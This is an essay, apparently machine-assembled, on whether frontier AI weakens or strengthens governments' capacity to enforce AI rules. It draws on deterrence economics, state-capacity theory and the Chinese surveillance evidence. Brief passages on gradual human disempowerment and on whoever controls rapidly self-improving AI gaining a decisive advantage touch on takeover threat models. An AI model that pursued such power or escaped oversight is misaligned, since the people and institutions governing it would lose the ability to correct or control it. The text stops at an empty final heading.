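# Could frontier AI erode the state's capacity to enforce its own AI rules?

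## What state capacity is and what it takes to enforce an AI rule

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, while legal authority is its right to make them. A regulator can have the legal power to inspect AI models but employ nobody who knows how. Several governments now have rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Frontier AI may also change how much money, skill and information those governments have compared with the companies they regulate. Some observers expect AI to drain these resources from the state, others expect it to make the state stronger, and others think capacity depends mostly on what politicians choose to fund and enforce.

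### The rules now on the books

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Eight of the bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery, since December 2026. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come from individual states. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to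 publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, gives January 2027. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois followed with S.B. 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which adds a yearly audit, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). China regulates particular services rather than relying on one general AI statute. Its rules on public generative AI services date from August 2023, and providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

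### State capacity and its parts

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of a ruler with despotic power but little infrastructural power is the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded but struggles to reach people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies are the reverse. Their leaders cannot seize property on a whim, but the tax office can deduct tax from wages before workers receive them.

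State capacity, as used here, is close to Mann's infrastructural power. Mann also argued, in a qualification that matters for large AI companies, that democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least compared with most states in history.

State capacity has several parts. Administrative capacity is the staff, skills, data and procedures that agencies use to handle cases. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Enforcement capacity is the ability to detect breaches of a rule, prove them and impose sanctions that change behaviour. An agency can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a well-staffed office that processes applications quickly may still lose its cases in court.

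In *The Origins of State Capacity*, the economists Besley and Persson explain why governments cannot create capacity at the moment they need it. In their model, past investment limits the policies a government can choose today. For example, a person who moves into the informal economy can still earn some share of her normal income there, untaxed. If that share is 60%, any tax rate above 40% drives her out of the taxed economy. To raise that limit, the state has to build a tax administration and a system for monitoring compliance, and it has to pay for them before it knows how badly it will need the money. States often made these investments because of war. Britain introduced an income tax in its 1798 budget, under pressure from the Napoleonic wars, and in 1944 it began deducting tax from wages as people earned them.

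Besley and Persson apply the same reasoning to legal capacity, meaning the courts, judges and property registers that limit how well a state can enforce private contracts. They find that fiscal and legal capacity are typically complements, so a state with more of one gains more from investing in the other. Their legal capacity concerns disputes between private parties, which makes it narrower than the capacity to enforce a regulation against a firm. But the lesson about timing still applies, because a legislature can write new duties for AI developers fairly quickly, while model evaluators, secure testing facilities and judges who can follow the evidence take years to assemble.

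### What officials can see

Capacity also depends on how far a society is recorded in forms that officials can read and act on, which the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. His 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other towns have a Durham Road too. These names work for locals but confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route 77.

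Scott traces much of the history of government through such projects. When Florence surveyed its population for tax and manpower in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where officials had less reach. Local elites had reasons to keep officials uninformed, since the state could not easily take wealth it did not know about. An outsider without local knowledge needs a guide from inside the community, whom Scott calls a "local tracker", and the guide can mislead him.

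A regulator facing a frontier AI company is in much the same position. The company knows what data it used, what its internal tests found and how its staff use unreleased models. The regulator mostly learns these things from the company.

Scott's essay also describes how a measure can change what it measures. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, a sensible proxy for size that was easy to use. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. AI law also relies on proxies, and developers may have similar reasons to design around them.

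### From a written rule to a changed company

To enforce a rule, an authority has to identify who the rule covers, obtain information about them, check that information, detect a breach, prove it, impose a sanction and make sure the offender then complies. Weakness at any one of these steps can make the rule ineffective.

Regulators usually identify frontier AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 and add a revenue test of $500 million a year. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two. These are outside estimates; the developers hold the exact figures. A compute threshold can also miss a model that is very capable despite using little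 training compute, which worried legislators after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's legislators considered a more limited version of this procedure but dropped it.

Once the authority knows whom it is dealing with, it needs information. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Authorities also receive incident reports, which California and Illinois typically require within 15 days, or within 24 hours where there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines from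 two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms. All of this information comes from the company. Whistleblower protection gives authorities a source that management does not control, which is why CSIS regards its removal from New York's final text as a missed opportunity.

Testing means checking the company's account against the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* summary describes a power to evaluate models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. This is a strong legal power, but using it takes people who can design a test for, say, whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and who can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that failed to show it during the test. Among US states, Illinois requires an outside auditor for such work, while California and New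 York let developers decide whether to use one and require them only to disclose whether they did.

A breach may be hard to recognise because much of frontier AI law requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The regulator has to determine whether staff did what the document promised, possibly months before release. Vague promises make this harder. Technical standards would help by turning general duties into requirements an inspector can check, but they have been slow to arrive. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems and a second in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

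Proving a violation is a separate problem from detecting it. An engineer at the regulator may be convinced that a company skipped a test, but the company has a right to answer the allegation and can take the decision to court. The regulator therefore needs preserved records, results that another expert can reproduce, and lawyers who can defend both. This is harder when a developer updates its model every few weeks, because the version that broke the rule may no longer be in service.

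To enforce a rule, the state must also be able to sanction the company. For general-purpose models, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Collecting a fine is fairly easy when the company has customers and assets in Europe, but changing what the company does afterwards can be harder. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the company cannot recall the copies.

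### When it pays to comply

How good does enforcement have to be? The standard way to think about this comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and resources in some other way. Suppose a firm gains g from a breach, the state catches and sanctions it with probability p, and the penalty is f. A firm that cares only about the average financial result expects to make g − p × f. It complies when

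p × f > g

which is the same as saying that p must exceed g / f.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of 30 billion euros, so the maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, is 900 million. Skipping a required safety measure would gain it 90 million, perhaps by bringing a release forward. For the expected fine to exceed that gain, the probability of a sanction must be above 90 / 900, or 10%.

The required 10% is the probability that the regulator succeeds at every step of enforcement. If it has a 50% chance of detecting the breach, a 50% chance of proving it once detected, and a 50% chance of making the fine stick in court, the overall probability is 12.5%, just above what is needed. If the chance of detection falls to 30%, the overall probability drops to 7.5% and the breach pays. The size of the fine matters just as much. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and if the company expects a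 fine of 300 million instead of 900 million, the required probability rises to 30%. If the gain exceeds the largest possible fine, no probability is high enough. California's S.B. 53 caps penalties at 1 million dollars per violation, so a breach worth 90 million would pay even if detection were certain, unless the state could count a great many violations or the company feared other consequences.

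A company may also lose customers or staff over a scandal, and an order to withdraw a model could hurt it far more than a fine. Attitudes to risk matter too. In Becker's model, offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a heavier penalty, and the reverse is true of those who dislike risk. The formula is best read as a rough minimum for a company that treats fines as a cost of business.

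Becker also showed why governments are tempted to rely on large penalties. Detection costs public money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so for offenders who are neutral about risk the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of punishment with an enormous penalty. A statutory cap on fines rules out that policy, so the government has to raise p instead, which takes state capacity. In the figures Becker used, wages and salaries made up 85 to 90% of American police costs. He noted that better technology, such as fingerprinting or wiretapping, makes any given level of enforcement cheaper. AI could do the same for regulators, though it could also help companies hide a breach or contest a case.

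### Kinds of erosion

State capacity can erode in absolute or relative terms. In absolute erosion, the state can do less than before. It may collect less tax, close fewer cases or lose the staff who ran its tests. In relative erosion, the state can do as much as before or more, but those it regulates have gained capacity faster. For example, an agency might once have been able to evaluate all ten models that companies released in a year, and now be able to evaluate twenty of the sixty they release. The number it can evaluate has doubled, but the share has fallen from all of them to a third.

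Mann gave a reason to take relative capacity seriously when he argued that virtually no technique of power belongs to the state by nature. Writing began as a tool of official accounting in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states, and it helped hold early empires together. Once simpler alphabets spread, traders and small trading cities used writing to rival those empires. States have also borrowed techniques from others, as the Soviet state did when it adopted accounting and surveillance methods that Western companies had pioneered. So the spread of a powerful new technique does not by itself determine who gains. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society have to grow in step, similarly compares the state's power with society's.

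The deterrence condition implies that relative erosion can happen without any decline at the agency. If p and f stay the same while the gain from a breach grows, a rule that used to deter will stop doing so. Fines tied to turnover partly offset this because f grows with the company, but fines with a fixed cap do not.

The cause of a change in state capacity matters as much as its direction. Some weaknesses are older than modern AI, such as slow courts and public pay scales that cannot match private salaries. Others result from government choices. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States have increasingly gone ahead anyway, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed the absence of a federal one on politicians "captive to special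 interests", according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Whether or not he was right about the motive, a shortage of inspectors does not explain a decision not to write a rule.

These distinctions determine which evidence is relevant. A claim of absolute erosion requires evidence that something the state does has declined over time, so a rise in tax receipts or completed cases would count against it. The same rise would not refute a claim of relative erosion, which also requires figures for the regulated companies. Attributing either kind of erosion to AI requires showing how AI caused it. The AI Office's staffing is a reasonable concern, since a regulator with empty posts is weak, but the vacancies are evidence of erosion by AI only if AI helped cause them, for example because AI companies are outbidding the office for the same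 engineers. The posts might instead be empty because the legislature never funded them, which is a budget decision.

Real cases can have more than one cause. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules was a political choice, and Raposo, a critic who thinks the Act demands too much, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only bought itself time. But one of the official reasons for the delay was that standards were missing, which is a shortage of administrative capacity. Neither explanation requires AI to have weakened the regulators. AI would be a cause if the standards bodies had kept to their timetable but the models had changed so quickly that each standard was out of date on publication.

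## The case that AI moves capacity from states to firms and individuals

Most people who argue that AI will weaken the state expect relative erosion, in which governments gain from AI but companies or private citizens gain faster. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe how this could happen once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They use AGI to mean a system that matches or beats nine in ten skilled adults at many kinds of mental work.

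### The narrow corridor

The framework comes from Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that free societies survive only in a narrow corridor where the powers of state and society balance each other. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" and suppresses individual freedom, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot provide basic services, keep order or protect rights. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to extend their power, and because a new technology can tip the balance without anyone intending it. Industrialisation, for example, made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democratic governments adapted in the early twentieth century by introducing social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

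Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so AI could shift capacity away from them by making private activity harder to track. AI should help officials measure more, but Bullock and colleagues point out that it also helps people obscure their affairs, for example by designing intricate financial structures or creating synthetic identities. They call this contest a "legibility arms race". Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials can follow, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

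The shift from cash to electronic payments made economic activity easier for governments to see and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Bitcoin and similar currencies then gave money launderers new options, even though the blockchain records every transaction. An AI regulator could have similar trouble tracing a model's training if the developer spread the work across a chain of companies in several countries, each holding only some of the records.

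Bullock and colleagues argue that the state could become an "absent Leviathan" if AGI spreads faster among individuals and civil society groups than within governments. A case they cite suggests why governments might be slow. In a field evaluation, a machine-learning model identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. This evidence comes from a single department and shows a missed opportunity more than a decline in capacity. Bullock and colleagues worry just as much about a despotic Leviathan, so they present the absent one as a danger, not a forecast.

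### Cheaper organisation outside the state

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier given an economic explanation of why AI might shrink the state. His argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays, draws on Ronald Coase's theory of the firm. Coase argued that companies do things in-house when finding, negotiating with and monitoring outside contractors would cost too much. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. People affected by a factory's pollution could in principle bargain with its owner, but in practice it is cheaper for the state to tax the pollution. If AI agents make such bargains cheaper by finding the parties, negotiating terms and checking that everyone complies, private groups can take over some work that used to need a government.

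Lower costs of this kind can also enlarge the state. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the spread of railways and telegraph lines across the United States between 1817 and 1905. They found that politicians could better monitor distant officials as a result, and that this was an important reason the federal bureaucracy grew.

Hammond nevertheless expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private organisations adopt AI much faster than governments do and liberal constitutions restrict the state more than they restrict private bodies. If AI made lie-detection software almost perfectly reliable, for example, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves. But an employer could secretly record a worker and run the recording through the software, and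 a law against this would be nearly impossible to enforce.

The example is less persuasive when the state is regulating a company. American courts do not let corporations claim the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, and the EU's AI Office can demand a developer's internal documents. The speed of adoption is a more serious concern.

The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes what might follow if the US government barely adapts. Hammond calls this the default scenario and its dates informed speculation. Governments that are slow to adapt break up or retreat to a few core functions, and private bodies provide the rest. In the early 2030s, agencies can no longer keep track of a booming economy. Income shifts from labour to capital, AI accountants complicate everyone's tax affairs, revenue falls, and the tax authority audits far fewer returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm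 the courts, so companies increasingly take their disputes to private arbitrators.

AI regulation follows the same pattern. By about 2030, the government requires safety evaluations for the most powerful models. After 2040, very powerful computers are so common that this system breaks down, and private infrastructure providers take over enforcement from the state by deciding which AI systems may run.

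Hammond offers ride-sharing as a small-scale precedent. Cities used to control taxis through licences. Apps such as Uber then matched drivers with riders directly and used ratings to police quality, and in markets like New York City the taxi share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. The companies took over much of the daily work of supervising drivers, but New York still regulates them. Its taxi commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers.

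### Why states look after their citizens

Other writers go beyond Hammond's question of whether the state could still do its job and ask whether it would have a reason to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' labour and taxes, so a state that lived mainly off taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure citizens were represented. AI companies could meanwhile use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still.

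In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that needs productive taxpayers has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, but one funded by oil can do without most of these. This is one explanation for the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect similar rents by selling access to their systems, and governments to depend increasingly on taxing them.

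They also suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries start to rely on AI companies for revenue the way those two rely on oil, that would be a sign that the curse is taking hold.

The evidence from oil states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, but it already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found the oil. These differences count against simpler versions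 of the argument. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper that proposes taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to act, lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, along with Saudi Arabia, but that description is hard to reconcile with Oman's health record.

Even if the comparison with oil holds, it does not predict a weak state. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments "far more infrastructural power", in Mann's sense. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe a political future with an effective bureaucracy that citizens no longer control. The danger is then that a state could enforce its AI rules but has strong reasons not to. A finance ministry that relied on three AI companies for a third of its revenue would hesitate to let a regulator order one of them to withdraw a model.

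Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Society slides towards disaster in them without meaningful opposition, but people who lose work and influence usually organise, protest and demand new policies, as the workers who won social insurance a century ago did. Drago and Laine's partial answer is that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless. That answer fits autocracies better than democracies, where people can vote a government out. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, also disputes that the link between taxation and representation is so crucial, since pensioners pay little tax on wages but get plenty of attention from politicians.

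### Concentration and dispersal

These arguments contain two different predictions about where capacity goes. In one, it concentrates in a few companies. In the other, it spreads to individuals and small groups. The concentration version runs as follows:

1. A few companies control the most capable models and the computing power needed to run them. (Empirical)
2. Governments come to rely on those companies for services, expertise or revenue. (Empirical, partly a forecast)
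3. Punishing a company becomes costlier for a government that relies on it. (Empirical)
4. Governments do not develop alternatives in time. (Empirical, a forecast)
5. A state has lost enforcement capacity if its threats no longer change a company's behaviour, even if its budget and staff have grown. (A matter of definition)
6. So states lose enforcement capacity over the largest AI companies, although the law stays the same. (Conclusion)

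Good evidence supports the first premise. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) emphasises that private firms also decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. On the second and third premises, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that a state can keep legal jurisdiction over a service yet be unable in practice to change providers without disrupting it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, add that a regulator can require a system to be transparent without being able to tell whether it is. They think the problem is worst for governments in the Global South, which often depend on infrastructure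 they do not control and face companies with far greater technical and legal resources.

However, the 90% figure describes countries, not companies. The leading developers are American and Chinese firms, with offices, staff and data centres within reach of their own governments. Other countries depend on how those two governments regulate as well as on the companies' commercial decisions. Some of the capacity that most states lose may therefore go to the United States and China.

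The dispersal version has different premises:

1. Capable AI becomes cheap and available to almost anyone. (Empirical)
2. It lets individuals and small groups do what used to take a large organisation, including hiding their activities from officials. (Empirical)
3. Agencies adopt AI more slowly than the people they regulate. (Empirical)
4. Agencies therefore detect and prove a smaller share of breaches. (Empirical, and true only if the gains to rule-breakers outweigh the gains to agencies)
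5. A rule stops deterring people when the probability of a sanction falls below g / f, the gain from a breach divided by the penalty. (Theoretical, from Becker's model)
6. So rules that used to deter people stop doing so. (Conclusion)

Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave* summarises a book in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues for the first two premises. He expects everyone from billionaires to "street hustlers" to have the same tools, and he thinks this spread of power could threaten the existence of the nation-state. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least support. Testing it requires comparing how much AI helps agencies with how much it helps those who evade them, and neither Suleyman's prediction nor Hammond's scenario includes that comparison.

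The two versions would pose different problems for an enforcement agency. If capacity concentrates, the agency knows whom to investigate but struggles to prove its case or impose a penalty that hurts. If capacity disperses, it could easily punish any one offender but would have trouble finding them all. A remedy for one problem may worsen the other. Drago and Laine, for instance, want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people so that a few companies do not hold all the power, but such wide access is what worries Suleyman.

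Both versions could come true together. A few companies might keep the best models while everyone else uses slightly older ones that are good enough to overwhelm an agency. Hammond's scenario for the 2040s combines both, with individuals as powerful as today's large corporations and corporations as powerful as today's states.

### Earlier predictions of the state's decline

People made similar predictions about the internet. In a 1995 television interview preserved by Elon University, the internet pioneer Stewart Brand said that if strong encryption and large numbers of financial transactions came to the internet, people would stop paying taxes, and governments might be left taxing mainly possessions. A year later, in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, the activist John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear.

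James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg went further in their 1997 book *The Sovereign Individual*, arguing that people would move assets across borders electronically, beyond the taxman's reach, according to Kirkus Reviews. They wrote that "All nation-states are on death watch", as quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals*. The book became exceptionally influential in the technology world, according to *Sovereign Nonsense*, a critical essay from RadicalxChange.

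*The Sovereign Individual* did predict digital currency. But governments in rich countries still collect about a third of national income in tax, roughly the same share as in the mid-1990s, and American states now make online retailers collect sales tax. Even the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote the preface to the book's 2020 printing, thought it got many things wrong, perhaps above all the rise of China.

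The political economist Susan Strange made a more careful argument in *The Retreat of the State* (1996). She argued that authority had shifted from governments to markets, multinational companies and bodies such as the big accountancy firms, even as states kept interfering in citizens' daily lives. This is close to claiming relative erosion, and much of it still looks right. The title overstates the case, since governments later rescued failing banks in 2008 and closed borders and businesses in 2020. Strange's claim that large firms gain power has held up better than the claim that individuals escape state control.

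Brand, Barlow and *The Sovereign Individual* underestimated how much online life would depend on intermediaries. People reach the internet through service providers and move money through banks, card networks and exchanges, and governments can give orders to all of them. Each is a point of control, meaning a person, firm or facility that a state can reach and use to compel others.

Hammond, who was an anarchist as a teenager, says in the second part of *AI and Leviathan* that he came to believe a world without states would quickly return to centralised government. Small jurisdictions would be easy to conquer, so they would merge, harmonise their laws and form alliances. He makes an exception for dramatic technological change, and thinks AI may be such a change. The internet reduced some of the effort of finding, bargaining with and monitoring people, whereas AI agents could do much of that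 work themselves, around the clock.

Drago and Laine likewise argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could do a worker's whole job. A laptop made an analyst more productive but could not replace the analyst, so the employer still needed the analyst and the state still had a worker to tax. They add that, unlike oil, AI does not run out, so a government that relies on it for revenue would have little reason to develop other industries.

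These are reasons to expect AI to change society more than the internet did, but they do not show that states will lose their points of control. If a few companies dominate, their offices and data centres are easy to find, at least for host governments. Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone with a suitable private computer can run one without a provider's permission. But to make money from it, the user usually has to sell something, open a bank account or register a company, and the state can intervene at those points as it does now. The state has fewer chances to intervene when the user is not seeking money, as in a cyberattack motivated by malice.

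## The case that AI makes states better at enforcement

People who expect AI to strengthen the state usually start with the cost of enforcement, most of which is labour. Inspectors visit premises, auditors read accounts and lawyers prepare cases. No agency can afford to check everyone, so it checks a sample and relies on the threat of a penalty to deter the rest. If AI can do much of this work cheaply, the agency can check far more. The state would also keep powers that companies lack, such as arresting people and seizing property.

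### Perfect enforcement

Bullock and colleagues illustrate the effect of cheaper monitoring with security cameras. Police usually look at footage after someone reports a crime, whereas an AI model could watch every feed all the time. The state could then enforce existing rules more strictly and also monitor activities it used to ignore. The extreme case is "perfect enforcement", in which people face a penalty even for minor infractions that officials once overlooked for lack of time.

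Bullock and colleagues give the example of the 2022 recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty. This is illegal, but police officers have discretion and mostly let it go. Tesla's software did the same, and the US road safety regulator treated it as a defect. Tesla had programmed it as a feature that let cars pass some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, though Bullock and colleagues wrongly say the software learned it from data on human driving. The company disabled the feature in about 54,000 cars with a software update.

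The regulator got this result without AI or even cameras. It only had to deal with one company, whereas it would once have had to catch thousands of drivers one at a time. Automation can make a rule much easier to enforce in this way, as long as the regulator can find out what the software does.

Better monitoring also reduces the fine a regulator needs to deter a breach. In the earlier example of a breach worth 90 million euros, with a 50% chance each of detection, proof and success in court, the fine has to exceed 720 million euros. Perfect detection would halve that to 360 million, but would not improve the odds of proof or success in court.

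Bullock and colleagues are wary of perfect enforcement. Legislators often write strict rules on the assumption that officials will use their judgement, and applying those rules to the letter could be oppressive. But doing so might also expose badly drafted laws and push legislators to fix them. Frontier AI law could have a similar problem, because developers would probably promise less if a regulator penalised every small departure from their published safety frameworks.

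### Powers that only states have

A state controls its territory, runs courts and police, and decides who may do business within its borders. Frontier developers are quite exposed to these powers because they train their models in large data centres, which need land, a grid connection and huge numbers of specialised chips. Officials can easily find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town.

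Some researchers conclude that governments will take control of advanced AI once they take it seriously. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as closer to work in progress, argues that a private company that built AGI first would be less likely to end up governing the world than a government or group of governments that did so. The company's own government would start with far more hard power, could monitor the company, and could take it over by force when it became too powerful. The note therefore concludes that a private AGI project would probably come under government leadership anyway, but through a hasty transition.

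The United States did something similar with nuclear technology, which Congress put under federal control in 1946. But governments have a mixed record of containing powerful technologies. They greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States largely failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Frontier AI needs large facilities, as nuclear technology does, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, like encryption software. The argument also assumes that officials will notice in time. Forethought thinks that if AI began improving itself very quickly, whoever controlled it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone else could react.

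Government control of AI already has political support in the United States, judging by its opponents' complaints. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for government control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for wanting the government to own stakes in AI companies. Ownership could give the state better information about a developer, but it would also create a conflict of interest because the government would lose money whenever its regulator ordered a recall.

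### Agencies with the same tools

Agencies can also use AI for their own paperwork. Bullock and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing a policy analyst's job by splitting it among several other agents. One reviews the licensing rules, another checks the case law, and another contacts outside parties for data. A human official then approves or rejects the final recommendation. An agency that regulates AI could work similarly, with some agents comparing a developer's safety framework with its incident reports while others rerun the developer's tests. The agency in the earlier example, which could evaluate only a third of new models, could evaluate all of them once each evaluation cost a third as much.

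A regulator that can legally demand internal documents may gain more from AI than the companies it regulates, even though they have access to the same models. Ten officials could never read a million internal messages, so until recently there was little point in demanding that many. AI can process that volume, which makes the regulator's existing legal power more useful.

It is less clear how far agencies have got in using AI. In 2023 the US government listed over 1,000 uses of AI across its departments and agencies. According to Bullock and colleagues, most of these produced or simplified data or supported human decisions, and none involved agents completing varied, complex tasks on their own. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the research on government automation that Bullock and colleagues cite recommends leaving a decision entirely to AI only if it is clear, repeatable and fairly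 simple. Deciding whether a developer did enough to stop its model helping with a cyberattack doesn't meet any of these criteria. The developer may well contest the decision in court, so although AI can find the relevant evidence, an official will still have to defend the conclusion.

### Evidence from China

The best evidence that AI has already strengthened a state comes from Chinese facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified about 28,000 contracts in which police forces and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

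When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs. This is consistent with AI replacing some enforcement labour.

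It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials cannot control. Weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. One extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by at least half when agencies had bought high-resolution cameras as well. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

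The result could also arise if the prefectures that bought more AI were better run. To check this, the researchers looked at AI purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, and found no similar effect on unrest. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the technology was not randomly assigned. The main estimate is also fairly imprecise, and in the version with the fewest controls it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's coercive power, not that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

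Newer work suggests that this use of AI is spreading. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and are especially likely to buy it from China after domestic unrest. These imports coincide with a decline in the quality of their institutions, although the timing does not show which causes which. General-purpose models may make such systems easier to build. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that widely available language models can classify text and analyse social networks, as state surveillance systems already do.

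*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is more sceptical, arguing that people who fear the state hide their views, so a model trained on their behaviour learns from misleading signals. It will miss some opponents and flag some innocent people, for example by confusing two neighbours' faces. Both kinds of error harm the state politically. An AI regulator would have a related problem, because companies write their filings knowing that the regulator will read them.

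### The despotic Leviathan

The Chinese evidence also shows why many people would not welcome a stronger state. Bullock and colleagues think AI could produce a despotic Leviathan even in a country that is now free, partly because it makes monitoring cheap. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, and that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian regimes.

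AI could also make states better at enforcement by replacing officials. Governments need thousands of officials to carry out their decisions, and those officials have loyalties of their own and sometimes refuse improper orders. If AI systems did their work, a few people at the top could control the whole administration. Such a state might be very good at enforcing AI rules against companies while exempting itself. The EU's AI Act already does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so stronger enforcement of the Act would do little to restrain a government's most dangerous uses.

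### From watching citizens to supervising companies

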